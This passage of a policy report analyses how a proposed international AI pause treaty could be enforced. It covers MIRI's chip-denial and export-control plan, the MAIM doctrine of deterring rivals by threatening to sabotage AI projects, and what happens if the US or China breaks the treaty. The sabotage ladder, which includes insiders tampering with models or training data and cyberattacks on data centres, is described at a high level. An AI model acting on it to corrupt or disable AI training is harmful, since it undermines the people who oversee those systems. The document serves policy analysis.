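The countries in the treaty could also refuse to supply those outside it. In a post on the forum LessWrong, MIRI argues that a pause could succeed without every country if members controlled chips, fabs and access to cloud computing. Article VI of the draft presumes that members will refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to outsiders. Outsiders could still rent computing power in member countries, but inspectors would monitor those chips too. Scher and colleagues would consider banning such rentals, and even access to existing models, if necessary.

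MIRI's proposal would also put pressure on companies and people. Members could ban imports of AI services from countries outside the treaty, so that firms there would gain less from ignoring the treaty's rules. Members would forbid their citizens to fund, teach or assist banned research anywhere, and researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to do safer work, which would make them more expensive for an outsider to hire.

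Customs officers and export agencies in the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment would do most of this enforcement. It has a much firmer legal basis than an air strike, since a state can generally decide what leaves its territory. Trade agreements might complicate this, but they usually contain exceptions for national security.

The method has one large gap, which is the hardware that outsiders already own. MIRI expects those chips to wear out, but this could take a long time. Suppose a country outside the treaty had 100,000 H100-equivalents and a tenth of them failed each year. After five years it would have

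100,000 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 59,000,

and these could perform the forbidden 10²⁴ operations in less than five hours. Better training methods would also make those chips more useful each year. MIRI therefore considers it vital that every country with a very large number of chips joins. Denial would work well against a country that has few chips and cannot make its own, such as most of the world today, and poorly against one that filled its data centres before the treaty began.

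MIRI also acknowledges that the cost of watching outsiders could discourage small countries from joining early. The founders, above all the United States and China, would have to pay for most of the surveillance at first. A member might also secretly move its own research to a country outside the coalition.

### Threatening sabotage without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival powers can restrain each other without any agreement. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They say that a state which tried to gain a monopoly through superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project, and that this should deter it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

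The rivals would begin with espionage. They could then turn to covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with a model, its training data or a chip factory, or hackers disrupt the training so that the finished system performs poorly. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant would come next, followed by physical attacks and, in dire circumstances, wider hostilities. A government could bury its data centres to protect them from missiles, but by one estimate this would push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars and make the site very hard to expand.

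Under this arrangement, nobody takes control of the chips. Intelligence agencies and armed forces decide which projects are dangerous, and companies keep their hardware unless a state disables or destroys it. Governments do not have to pass implementing legislation or admit foreign inspectors. These are advantages over a treaty that neither the United States nor China is ready to sign.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers threats of sabotage a possible default if states neither race freely nor reach an agreement. It argues that this arrangement can be stable only if each side can see and sabotage what the other is doing. Both conditions could disappear if training spreads across many sites or a company makes a breakthrough that needs fewer chips. The paper also cites Allied sabotage of Germany's wartime nuclear programme. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos destroyed the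 heavy-water equipment at Vemork, but the Germans had it running again within months, and the Allies had to attack the plant again.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the related objection that better surveillance could make it harder to place saboteurs inside a project, and that stronger computer security could keep hackers out. A missile attack would then be the only remaining threat, a situation the paper describes as dangerously unstable. A government that could not interfere quietly would have to choose between bombing its rival and letting the project continue.

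Another weakness of MAIM is that it has no agreed limit, so each government has to guess which training run would provoke an attack. The MIRI draft at least gives a number. A state also can't easily prove its innocence without inspectors. Sabotage is therefore more convincing as a way to back up a treaty than as a replacement for one. Scher used the escalation ladder from *Superintelligence Strategy* this way in his talk, to illustrate what might happen after milder enforcement failed.

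### If the United States or China broke the treaty

If the United States or China broke the treaty, it could veto action against itself in both the Executive Council and the UN Security Council.

Article XII avoids this obstacle on paper, since a state needs no vote before it takes a Protective Action. China could decide that a data centre in Texas was training a superintelligence and attack it, and the treaty would oblige the United States not to retaliate. No American president would keep that promise, and no Chinese leader would keep it if the United States attacked China. Each country has hundreds of nuclear weapons that can reach the other, and no state has ever bombed a nuclear power to enforce an arms treaty. Covert sabotage would be less dangerous, especially if the target could pretend that nothing had happened, but the attacker could not be sure that it would.

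The end of the INF Treaty on missiles is a more realistic guide. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating it. Years of complaints and sanctions did not change Russia's behaviour, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Under the general law of treaties, a serious breach by one party can allow another to suspend its own obligations, so the usual penalty for a great power is that its rival stops complying too.

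Threatening to drop the limits if a rival breaks them makes sense under an ordinary arms treaty, because each side would rather keep the limits than lose them. The threat is weaker under a pause treaty if governments accept MIRI's reasons for having one. A state that believes any superintelligence would kill everyone gains nothing by building its own in response, and its rival may know this and doubt the threat. The threat is more credible if leaders mainly fear losing a military or commercial race, but then they would also be more tempted to cheat.

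The United States and China have some leverage over each other through trade. In October 2025 China announced wide controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts, and within weeks the two governments agreed a truce in their trade dispute. The United States can restrict access to chip designs and persuade its allies to withhold equipment. But export restrictions on AI hardware would hurt China more than the United States, because American companies already have the largest stock of chips and close ties to the firms that make new ones. If the United States broke the treaty, China would have to put pressure on other parts of the American economy.

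Negotiators could borrow the snapback idea to get around the vetoes. The treaty could make certain benefits expire unless both members renewed them, so either government could punish a violator alone by refusing to renew. These benefits might include permission to buy chipmaking equipment or, once engineers can build secure licences, the licences that keep chips running. A government could also abuse this power, as the United States tried to do in 2020 when it invoked snapback against Iran two years after leaving the nuclear deal. Most members of the Security Council rejected that attempt, but a council of two would have no majority to overrule a member that abused its power.
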